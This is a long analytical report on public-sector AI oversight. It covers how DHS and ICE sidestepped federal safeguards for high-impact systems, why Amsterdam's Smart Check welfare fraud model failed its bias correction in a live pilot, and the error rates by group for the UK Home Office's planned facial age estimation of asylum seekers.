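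In July 2026 CBP downgraded another system, which lets travellers verify their identity on a mobile device. It gave no justification and deleted the information it had published about the safeguards. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called this perhaps the most troubling entry, because CBP "had previously done the work" and then deleted the evidence. DHS did explain why it downgraded a visa database with face recognition, which it described as an advanced search function. It also upgraded an airport security tool to high-impact.

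A second way to avoid the seven practices is to run a pilot, which is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency still has to apply the practices where practicable. In July ICE relabelled its licence plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It also deleted the tool's safeguard information, all of which had read "in-progress". Mobile Fortify has been used 100,000 times, so it would be hard to describe as a pilot.

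The third is a waiver, which the chief AI officer can grant for a practice after finding in writing that following it would do more harm than good to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably hold up critical operations. ICE might argue, for example, that an appeal process would slow urgent arrests. But the officer has to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. FedScoop mentions no waiver for Mobile Fortify.

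An agency that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has a reason to prefer reclassification to a waiver. With a waiver, the agency admits that a system is dangerous enough to need a safeguard and explains why it won't have one. Reclassifying the system removes the requirement for the safeguards.

By July ICE had retired two high-impact systems. One was the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. The other was an AI tool for screening job applicants' CVs. The deadline may have contributed, but FedScoop gives no official reason for either decision.

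### Can an agency enforce a rule against itself?

Under M-25-21, almost everyone who judges a system works for the agency that wants to use it. The agency classifies the system, tests it and grants any waiver, and the independent reviewer also comes from within the agency. Vought encourages agencies to let the official responsible for the system's results accept its risks. At ICE, that could be someone whose superiors mostly care about arrests. In Europe, an independent authority will have to assess at least some immigration software before it is sold.

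There are good reasons to leave much of this to the agency. Its staff know how they use a system and what would happen without it, and they can be held responsible if they accept a risk they understand. DHS alone has more than 50 high-impact uses, so requiring outside approval for each could delay useful tools along with harmful ones. Several other agencies met the deadline without an outside assessor.

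The rule also did some good at DHS, where the inventory forced ICE to admit publicly that it was using an app whose impacts it hadn't identified and revealed which company supplied the technology. Lawmakers and journalists could then ask much better questions.

But disclosure didn't make ICE stop using the app before the deadline, and there is no public sign that it stopped afterwards. An agency that considers an app essential to its mission is very unlikely to switch it off because its own impact assessment is late, especially if nobody outside can force it to. OMB could demand an explanation, but the memo sets no penalty, and OMB is part of the same administration that wants more arrests.

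The agency could keep doing the assessment while someone else decides whether it may use a system without one. For example, Congress could require an agency to suspend any high-impact system whose test results and impact assessment haven't reached its inspector general by the deadline, and let affected people sue if it doesn't. Removing a system's high-impact label could also require the inspector general's agreement, at least for systems already in use. Under these rules, ICE would have had to either produce its evidence in April 2026 or tell its agents to stop using the app.

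## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: a correction that did not hold in the pilot

Amsterdam tested its welfare model before adopting it and dropped it when the results were bad, whereas ICE kept using Mobile Fortify while much of the evidence about it was missing. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to score welfare applications and pick out those that staff should investigate. The first version wrongly flagged too many people with foreign nationalities. The developers made a correction that worked on earlier applications, but in a 2023 pilot on new applicants, the corrected model wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often instead.

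*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of public-sector AI in use. Smart Check is an exception because the newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures, though the new ones led to the same conclusions.

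### What the model was meant to replace

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications for irregularities and can pass them to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces the joint investigation. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, said that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

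Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping applicants out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affected the score. They left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. But the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns that leaving out a sensitive characteristic often doesn't remove the bias, because other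 inputs may be linked to it. The number of addresses could be such an input if recent migrants move more often.

### Counting wrongful investigations

The handbook tells developers to work out who might be harmed and how, then choose a fairness measure to match. For Smart Check, the city decided that the harm of being investigated without cause should fall evenly across groups. It therefore measured the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged.

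For the first version of the model, the rate of wrongful flags was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

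The city was right to start from the harm to applicants, but its measure made the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants look small. Among people whose applications didn't need investigating, the model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. The city's figures are lower and closer together because it divided the number of wrongly flagged people by all applicants in each group, including those the model was right to flag. The data contained many of those, especially among the non-Dutch.

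The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do before they adopt a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this comparison, the city might have assumed that any bias in the model was new, or that the model had copied it from the caseworkers.

### Reweighting the old cases

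The city had found the model's bias by running it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The developers then tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count more than others when the model learns.

Suppose the training data contains 600 people with Western nationalities, of whom 270 (45%) had a problem worth investigating, and 400 with non-Western nationalities, of whom 240 (60%) did. A model trained on this data can improve its predictions by picking up on anything linked to a non-Western nationality. These weights remove the association:

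| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
| Western, no problem | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |

After weighting, 51% of each group has a problem, so inferring nationality improves the model's predictions much less. The developers need each person's nationality to calculate the weights, even though it is not an input to the model.

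Amsterdam's developers changed the weights in the same directions, and the corrected model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in the earlier applications. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Before the pilot, the city announced both results in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms. The city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and could judge applications better than staff. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes both statements.

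The developers corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city hadn't noticed because it didn't check whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned in a letter that equal results for migrants overall could still hide discrimination against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

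### The pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model between April and August 2023, though Lighthouse Reports says the pilot began in June. This time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications with a real problem.

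openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. On performance, Lighthouse Reports is probably more reliable because it published the counts behind its analysis.

But any comparison with the caseworkers is unreliable. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare. The Pulitzer Center's text says a human reviewed each application at the same time. This may have been the enforcement employee who, according to the register, checked each flag before a full investigation. That check could catch the model's mistakes, but it wouldn't show whom a caseworker would have flagged without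 the model.

Both accounts could be right about bias. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 80 men and 98 women. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would be a much less convincing explanation.

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to stop. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He said afterwards that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, agreed that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, but he wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. The city council backed the alderman in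 April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The decision seems right even if the evidence of bias was inconclusive. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains that Dutch law allows a neutral-looking rule to disadvantage a protected group only if the rule is an effective and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. The model found no more problems than caseworkers did, so if it did disadvantage a protected group, it could hardly have passed that test.

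### Why the correction failed

The extra flags are easier to explain than the reversed bias. Over half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Suppose a model flags 60% of the applications that are worth investigating and 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 training cases, half of them worth investigating, it makes 300 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. Among 1,000 new applicants, of whom 70 are worth investigating, it makes 42 correct flags and 186 wrong ones. The share of wrong flags from the same model rises from a quarter to over four-fifths. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess flags by raising the threshold for flagging an application.

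A higher threshold wouldn't necessarily have fixed the bias, though. Reweighting changes how much the model relies on each input, and whether this makes the groups equal depends on how common those inputs are in each group. In this invented example, the original model flags people with several recent addresses, and the corrected one relies on previous benefits instead:

| | Wrongly flagged per 100 Dutch applicants | Wrongly flagged per 100 non-Dutch applicants |
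|---|---|---|
| Original model, old applications | 10 | 13 |
| Corrected model, old applications | 12 | 12 |
| Corrected model, new applications | 14 | 11 |

The last row differs from the second only because more of the new Dutch applicants, and fewer of the new non-Dutch ones, have received benefits before. This could happen if a local employer closed or the rules on who can apply changed.

The error rates may also have matched on the old applications partly by luck, because rates measured on small groups are imprecise. Developers who adjust a model until two such rates match are partly fitting it to random variation in the data, and the match will tend to disappear with new people.

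The labels are a third possible cause. Employees decided which flags were wrong, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Suppose the model flags 20 women and 20 men, and ten applications in each group contain a real error. If investigators find all ten errors among the men but miss three among the women, they will count 13 women and 10 men as wrongly flagged, although the model treated both groups alike. Labelling errors like these might explain why the pilot showed bias against the same groups as the caseworkers' own process did. Weerts warns that when labels are doubtful, equalising the error rates doesn't guarantee that the right people benefit. She also objects that technical corrections often ignore the cause of a gap. Better labels would help in the example of the missed errors, but not in the one with the new Dutch applicants.

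Amsterdam's results don't show which of these causes mattered most. To find out, the city could have had two employees independently judge a sample of the pilot's applications without seeing the model's score or the applicant's name. It could also have compared the model's inputs for the new applicants with those for the old ones.

### Testing on people who need the money

A live pilot can show things that a test on old files can't. Amsterdam learned how many current applicants the model would flag, and whether the correction still worked for them. A pilot can also show how staff respond to flags, for example whether they reject incorrect ones or assume the computer is right.

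Finding this out through a pilot exposes real applicants to the model's mistakes. Mansfield's volunteers agreed to walk past police cameras, but someone who needs welfare to pay the rent can't realistically refuse to take part in a test. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the 1,600 applicants, it subjected 160 people to a check they didn't need. The enforcement employee may have cleared many of them quickly, but others may have had to hand over bank statements or wait longer for their money.

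The city could have reduced this harm by first running the corrected model on new applications without showing caseworkers the scores. Caseworkers would have decided as usual, while other staff examined the flagged files and a random sample of the rest, without consequences for the applicants, as in the first test. This would probably have revealed the excess flags and any large bias before anyone was affected. A live pilot would then have been needed mainly to learn how staff used the flags. The city could also have compared the model with caseworkers fairly by randomly assigning half of the pilot's applications to each.

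A pilot also needs a stopping rule, which sets limits in advance and ends the pilot if the results cross them. Amsterdam said what it would measure, but the alderman required the city to prevent discrimination with certainty, which no pilot can establish. De Koning could therefore always ask for more time, and a critic could always say the evidence wasn't good enough.

A more useful rule might end the pilot if the model flags more than 10% of applicants, or if it wrongly flags any group over two percentage points more often than caseworkers do. The first limit could reveal a problem within weeks. A model that flags 20% of people would produce about 40 flags in 200 applications, compared with 14 at the caseworkers' usual rate. Testing the second limit takes longer because staff have to check the flags, and small groups provide few cases.

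Checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has about a 13% chance if the city applies it four times at equal intervals during the pilot. Researchers running medical trials usually require stronger evidence at each check to offset this. For a welfare pilot, it may be better to accept some false alarms, since stopping early only returns applicants to the existing process, while continuing with a bad model means more needless investigations.

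Weerts points out that Dutch law sets no fixed limit for an acceptable gap, and that the American rule of thumb (a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the comparison group's) doesn't apply. Several of the 14 data professionals interviewed for her report said developers shouldn't have to decide what is acceptable.

### The council that opposed the whole project

Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, about the model. The council first heard about the plan in autumn 2021, about two years after design work began. After the council's criticism, the developers removed several inputs, including age, but the council still wanted the city to stop. In March 2022, before the city had found any bias in its tests, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It said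 that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was "disproportionate".

A model with perfectly balanced error rates wouldn't have answered this objection. De Koning thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. But Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they had wanted to know whether the model would be to their advantage or disadvantage, which is a reasonable question about any test on people who can't opt out.

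The main reply is that caseworkers are biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said that stopping also meant choosing to return to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers. Weerts cites a study of Dutch student grant checks in which staff selecting students by hand chose those with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students.

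Van der Vliet accepted that the existing process discriminated, and said the council had always said so. The reply is a good argument for fixing that process, but it supports replacing caseworkers with a model only if the model does better, and Smart Check didn't clearly do better in the pilot. The council's argument about proportionality also has a weakness, because caseworkers already read every application and would look at much of the model's data, such as income and assets, anyway. The objection is more convincing against intrusive investigations, whether a caseworker or a model selects people for them, than against the scoring itself.

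De Zwart asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. With such a model, a wrong flag would lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an unnecessary home visit, so the city could tolerate a much higher error rate.

Other safeguards might not have persuaded the Participation Council. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of what benefit recipients think about AI in welfare decisions, using Smart Check as an example. A hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly and didn't change their basic rejection of such systems. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in the design. Amsterdam did this to some extent, but the Participation Council could influence only which inputs the model used. If the city had asked in 2019 whether to build the model at all, it might have saved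 much of the money. Even the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

The city abolished the Participation Council in 2024 through the *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*. Rules published by the City of Amsterdam (2025) provide for a new advisory council, made up of welfare clients and their organisations, that can give advice without being asked.

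Caseworkers are again screening applications through the process that the city's own analysis found was biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. It can already measure this bias by counting caseworkers' wrongful investigations for each group, as it did for the model.

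## Facial age estimation for young asylum seekers: when the people at risk are missing from the test

Amsterdam's staff could open an applicant's file and check whether the model had flagged her wrongly. The UK Home Office has a harder time checking software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. It wants to use the software on asylum seekers who say they are under 18 but whom immigration officers doubt, and it usually has no reliable record of their ages.

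Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, announced the plan in July 2025. According to her statement on UK Parliament's *Age assessment checks* (2025) page, the aim was to stop officials from mistaking adults for children "or vice versa". She hoped to bring the software into the asylum system in 2026, according to EIN, an immigration law news service, but that date has slipped. The Home Office's *Facial Age Estimation* guide of May 2026 states that nobody was using the software operationally yet, that testing would run throughout 2026 and that officials aimed to introduce it at the border in 2027. The timetable was the same in early November, when Jha (2026) reviewed the plan in *Classified Before Heard*.

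The Home Office has already chosen a supplier. Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* reports a three-year contract worth £322,000, which began on 1 June 2026. The main contractor is Akhter Computers, and the algorithm comes from Cognitec, which also made the biased search software in the Police National Database. But age estimation is a different product. Developers train it on photographs of people of known age, and it estimates the age of a new face without searching a database or identifying anyone.

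### The decision it would inform

When someone without documents claims to be a child and an officer doubts it, the Home Office treats them as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" an age "significantly over 18". Otherwise the person goes to a local authority as a child, and social workers often carry out a fuller assessment. The software would give officers an estimated age before they make that first decision, but they wouldn't use it on anyone they already accept is a child.

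Officers often get this decision wrong. Between July and December 2025 they judged 1,885 people who claimed to be children to be adults, according to Home Office figures reported by EIN. Only 949 of them later had a full assessment, which found that 326 were children. That is 17% of everyone judged an adult and 34% of those fully assessed. The true share is probably between the two, since people with strong cases are more likely to get a second assessment. Novara Media's *‘Racist’ AI Age-Detection Puts Migrant Children at Risk, Charity Warns* (2026) reports 755 such children for all of 2025, a figure that the Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity, took from Home Office data.

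### Two errors with unequal costs

A child whom officers treat as an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers, and may face detention and removal. The child also loses the right to have a responsible adult at the asylum interview. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported on a boy from central Africa who said he was 16. Officials told him he was too tall to be 16, put his age at 26 and sent him to live with hundreds of adults. GMIAU, an immigration charity in Greater Manchester, reports that children in asylum hotels feel deeply unsafe and isolated.

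The opposite error puts an adult among children, perhaps in a foster home or a school. Most young adults wouldn't harm anyone, but a few might, and the children have no say in who is placed with them.

Treating an adult as a child is easier to correct than treating a child as an adult. When officers doubt someone's age but treat them as a child, social workers often assess that person and may catch the mistake. A child whom officers treat as an adult has no right of appeal and, Jha explains, can challenge the decision only through judicial review, a court procedure that few teenagers could start without a lawyer.

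How sure officers should be before treating someone as an adult depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If placing a child among adults is nine times as bad as placing an adult among children, they should be more than 90% sure, because at 90% the expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). The present rule's wording, "very strongly suggest", implies that placing a child among adults is much worse, but the Home Office hasn't quantified the difference.

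### What a safety margin does

Shops that use age estimation when selling alcohol commonly ask for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25, although the legal limit is 18. The Home Office suggests its software could allow a similar margin, but the guide doesn't commit to a particular cut-off.

Suppose a system's estimates are right on average and spread around the true age in a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. That corresponds to an average error of about 2.4 years, close to the 2.5 years that the Home Office gives for the best systems around ages 16 to 18. The table also includes a group whose members look two years too old to the software on average:

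| Cut-off | 17-year-olds estimated at or above it | The same, in the group estimated two years too old | 21-year-olds estimated below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 63% | 16% |
| 20 | 16% | 37% | 37% |
| 22 | 5% | 16% | 63% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 2.3% | 91% |

With a cut-off of 18, the software would classify more than a third of 17-year-olds as adults. A cut-off of 25 almost eliminates that error, but the software would then not identify 91% of 21-year-olds as adults. It would still identify about 95% of 30-year-olds as adults, but officers can probably recognise them without it.

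The margin also changes the difference between groups. With a cut-off of 18, a 17-year-old in the overestimated group is 1.7 times as likely as other 17-year-olds to be classified as an adult. With a cut-off of 25, she is six times as likely, but the absolute gap falls from 26 percentage points to about two. The higher cut-off is still much better for her, because her risk falls from 63% to 2.3%. To reduce it to 0.4%, the risk other 17-year-olds face with a cut-off of 25, the Home Office would have to use a cut-off of 27, and about 98% of 21-year-olds in the other groups would then fall below it.

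### Errors by age, sex and region

Besides face search algorithms, NIST tests age estimation algorithms on about 11 million photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated August 2025) reports how often each algorithm estimated that a child was 25 or over. For Cognitec's 2025 entry, the rate was 0.3% at age 14, 0.9% at 15, 1.6% at 16 and 2.7% at 17, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth. The rate at 17 is about seven times the 0.4% in the example, partly because some groups have much higher rates than others.

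These are the results for 17-year-olds with three of the companies' algorithms, on good photographs taken in US immigration offices:

| Share of 17-year-olds estimated at 25 or over | Cognitec | Idemia | Innovatrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| East African girls | 8% | 3% | 17% |
| East African boys | 0.6% | 0% | 2% |
| West African boys | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| East Asian girls | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| East European girls | 0.6% | 3% | 2% |
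| East European boys | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for East African girls have margins of two to four points, so the ranking of the three products is uncertain, but Cognitec's gap between East African and East European girls is too large to dismiss. A buyer who looked only at average error could easily miss that gap. Innovatrics had the lowest average error overall in slides presented in April 2025 (Hanaoka, 2025, *FATE*), but its next version was the worst of these three products for East African girls. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that rankings still shifted with age, demographics, image resolution and cut-off.

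However, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that errors and differences between groups had fallen among the newest algorithms by May 2026. Cognitec's new version was among the five best at a cut-off age of 25, and its average error for East African women and girls had fallen.

Lighthouse Reports, which had also investigated Amsterdam's model, analysed NIST's results for that new version. With a cut-off of 18, the software classified more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults from the good office photographs, and more than two-thirds from webcam pictures taken by US border officers. It classified over half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, compared with under a quarter of East Europeans of the same age.

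The two-thirds figure applies only if the Home Office uses no safety margin. If the spread is again three years, the figure implies that the software typically estimates a 16-year-old's age at about 19 from a webcam picture. With a cut-off of 25, it would then classify about 3% of 16-year-olds as adults. Lighthouse Reports found that raising the cut-off reduces errors but increases the ratio between groups' error rates, as in the example. With a cut-off of 24, a West African 16-year-old was over ten times as likely as an East European one to be classified as an adult.

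### The Home Office's own test

The Home Office had evidence of this problem before it signed the contract. Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked internal report from April 2025, in which officials tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million images. The best algorithm estimated the average 17-year-old to be over 18. Its average error for males from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and its average error for girls from the region was 4.6 years. If nearly all of that error is overestimation, a 17-year-old girl from the region would typically be estimated to be 21 or 22, and about 13% would be estimated to be 25 or over. People from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group whose ages officials assessed in 2025.

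It isn't clear whether the best algorithm was Cognitec's, and the company may have improved its product since. Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that every algorithm NIST tests has such biases, and that those in its own algorithm are low for its level of accuracy. The company said it is working to reduce them through measures including more varied training data.

Most of the 2.5 million images came from visas and residence permits. Only about 500 of the people in the test had been photographed at first encounter, which is when officers would use the software. Those pictures were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people. If the 500 were spread evenly across ages 14 to 23, only about 50 would be 17, and perhaps a handful of those would be girls from any one region.

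### Who is missing from the tests

NIST's regional comparison leaves out several countries from which many people seek asylum in Britain. Its East African group includes people born in Ethiopia, Somalia and Sudan, among others, but not Eritrea, according to the country list on NIST (2026)'s page for Cognitec's algorithm. The comparison has no Middle Eastern group, so it gives no separate results for Iranians, Iraqis or Syrians.

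Even a Somali teenager in NIST's data may be a poor substitute for one who has just crossed the Channel in a small boat. According to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*, the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, argues that undernutrition, illness, chronic stress and long journeys affect growth and appearance. The leaked report partly supports this. Officials thought stress and travel appeared to affect accuracy, but couldn't separate the effect of people's health from that of bad photographs.

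Exhaustion and sun damage probably make a face look older, while undernutrition can delay puberty and might make a 17-year-old look younger. The average error across all asylum seekers could therefore be near zero even if the software overestimated some children's ages by several years.

Another gap arises because officers would use the software only on people whose claimed age they doubt, so the children assessed will mostly be those who look older than they are. If a 17-year-old has the face of a typical 19-year-old, both the officer and the software are likely to overestimate her age. The first table's column for the overestimated group is the better guide for her, even if the software has no bias against any nationality. The software's estimate is also weaker confirmation of the officer's view than it seems, since both are based on the same face.

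### Testing without birth certificates

To measure these errors directly, testers need people of known age who resemble the new arrivals. But officers dispute ages mainly when there are no documents, and people with documents may have had easier lives. According to a 2026 government study cited by POST, the main barrier to better accuracy and fairness is a shortage of high-quality, representative data, and the market is unlikely to solve this alone.

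The obvious substitute for a known age is the age that social workers decide on after a full assessment. These assessments draw on interviews and background as well as appearance, so they are much better than a quick visual judgement at the border, but they can also be wrong. If a social worker and the software both mistake a worn-looking 17-year-old for an adult, a tester would count the software's error as a correct result.

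The Home Office could solve part of the problem without knowing anyone's true age. It could take two photographs of each person on arrival, one with the usual equipment and one with a good camera in good light, and repeat the good one six months later. The difference between the two arrival estimates measures the effect of picture quality. If the good arrival photograph gives a higher age than the one taken six months later, the journey probably made the person look older. This wouldn't detect the lasting effects of hardship such as years of hunger. To measure those, the Home Office could recruit refugees from the same countries who have since obtained reliable birth records, though there may not be many.

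### The arguments over the plan

The government's case for the software is that it is fast and cheap, and that current methods are weak. An estimate takes seconds, and early work suggested it would cost a fraction of what X-rays or MRI scans would. POST puts the number of age assessment cases at 6,400 in the year to March 2026, so the contract comes to about £17 per case if the software is used in all of them. The Home Office adds that the estimate is repeatable and doesn't replace the officer's judgement, and that officers work under pressure.

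Officers already judge age from faces, and nobody publishes their error rates by nationality. A machine whose errors people can measure might be an improvement. Training officers is another way to improve the decisions. HIAS+JCORE's *Age assessment briefing* (2026) notes that many staff on duty when inspectors visited in November 2024 had no specialist training in age assessment.

Children's and refugee organisations disagree about whether the software should be used at all. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium could accept it as one part of a child-centred process, after independent validation, transparent testing and an assessment of its effect on children's rights. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls for the Home Office to scrap the plan. Human Rights Watch, which has written to the Home Office with the campaign group Foxglove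 and 61 others, fears that the software's advice will gradually be treated as authoritative. The British Association of Social Workers expects "major safeguarding mistakes", according to Local Government Lawyer.

That fear is reasonable, given how British police officers have sometimes relied on face search results. The Home Office also announced the contract with a promise to "crack down on fake claims by small boat arrivals posing as children", quoted in Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*. An officer who hears that message will probably pay more attention to an estimate of 23 than to one of 17.

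The Home Office's secrecy makes its case harder to accept. It refused to release the April 2025 test, saying it needed a "safe space" to debate the issue, and it disbanded its scientific committee on age estimation days before announcing the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, suspects this was because members "would have been quite damning". In October 2026 Foxglove complained in its campaign *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026) that the Home Secretary was still refusing to publish the impact assessments.

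The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review its testing and trial reports. This should help, but a review can't show how well the technology works for people who were never in the test.

### Evidence for use as one input

The evidence needed depends on what officers may do with an estimate. The safest arrangement would let an estimate stop officers from treating someone as an adult, but never give them a reason to do so. If two officers wanted to treat someone as an adult and the software put that person below 25, they would have to send the person to social workers instead. An overestimate then couldn't lead to a child being treated as an adult unless the officers had already decided on that. The main danger is that officers would become less careful because they expected the software to catch their mistakes. More adults would also be placed among children,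 at least until social workers had assessed them.

If a high estimate may also count against someone, the Home Office needs to show much more. Before testing, it should publish a cut-off age and the largest acceptable share of 16- and 17-year-olds estimated to be above it. That limit should be met for the worst-affected group and on real arrival photographs. With a cut-off of 25 and a limit of 1% for 17-year-olds, Cognitec's 2025 version would have failed even on good photographs.

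It should also show that officers make better decisions with the software than without it. In a trial, officers could record their own view first and then see the estimate in a random half of cases. Everyone they judged to be an adult would get a full assessment from social workers who didn't know the estimate. Officers made almost 1,900 such decisions in the second half of 2025, so six months should be enough to detect a fall from 17% to 12% in the share who turn out to be children. The trial would also show how often officers abandoned a correct view after seeing the estimate.

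Relying on facial age estimation alone would require far more precise technology. With a cut-off of 18, a system that misjudged no more than 1% of people who have just turned 17 and 1% of those who have just turned 19 would need errors with a standard deviation of about five months, a seventh of the three years in the example. It would have to be that precise for every nationality, including people whose faces have changed because of hunger or violence. Faces probably don't contain that much information about age, because people mature at different rates.
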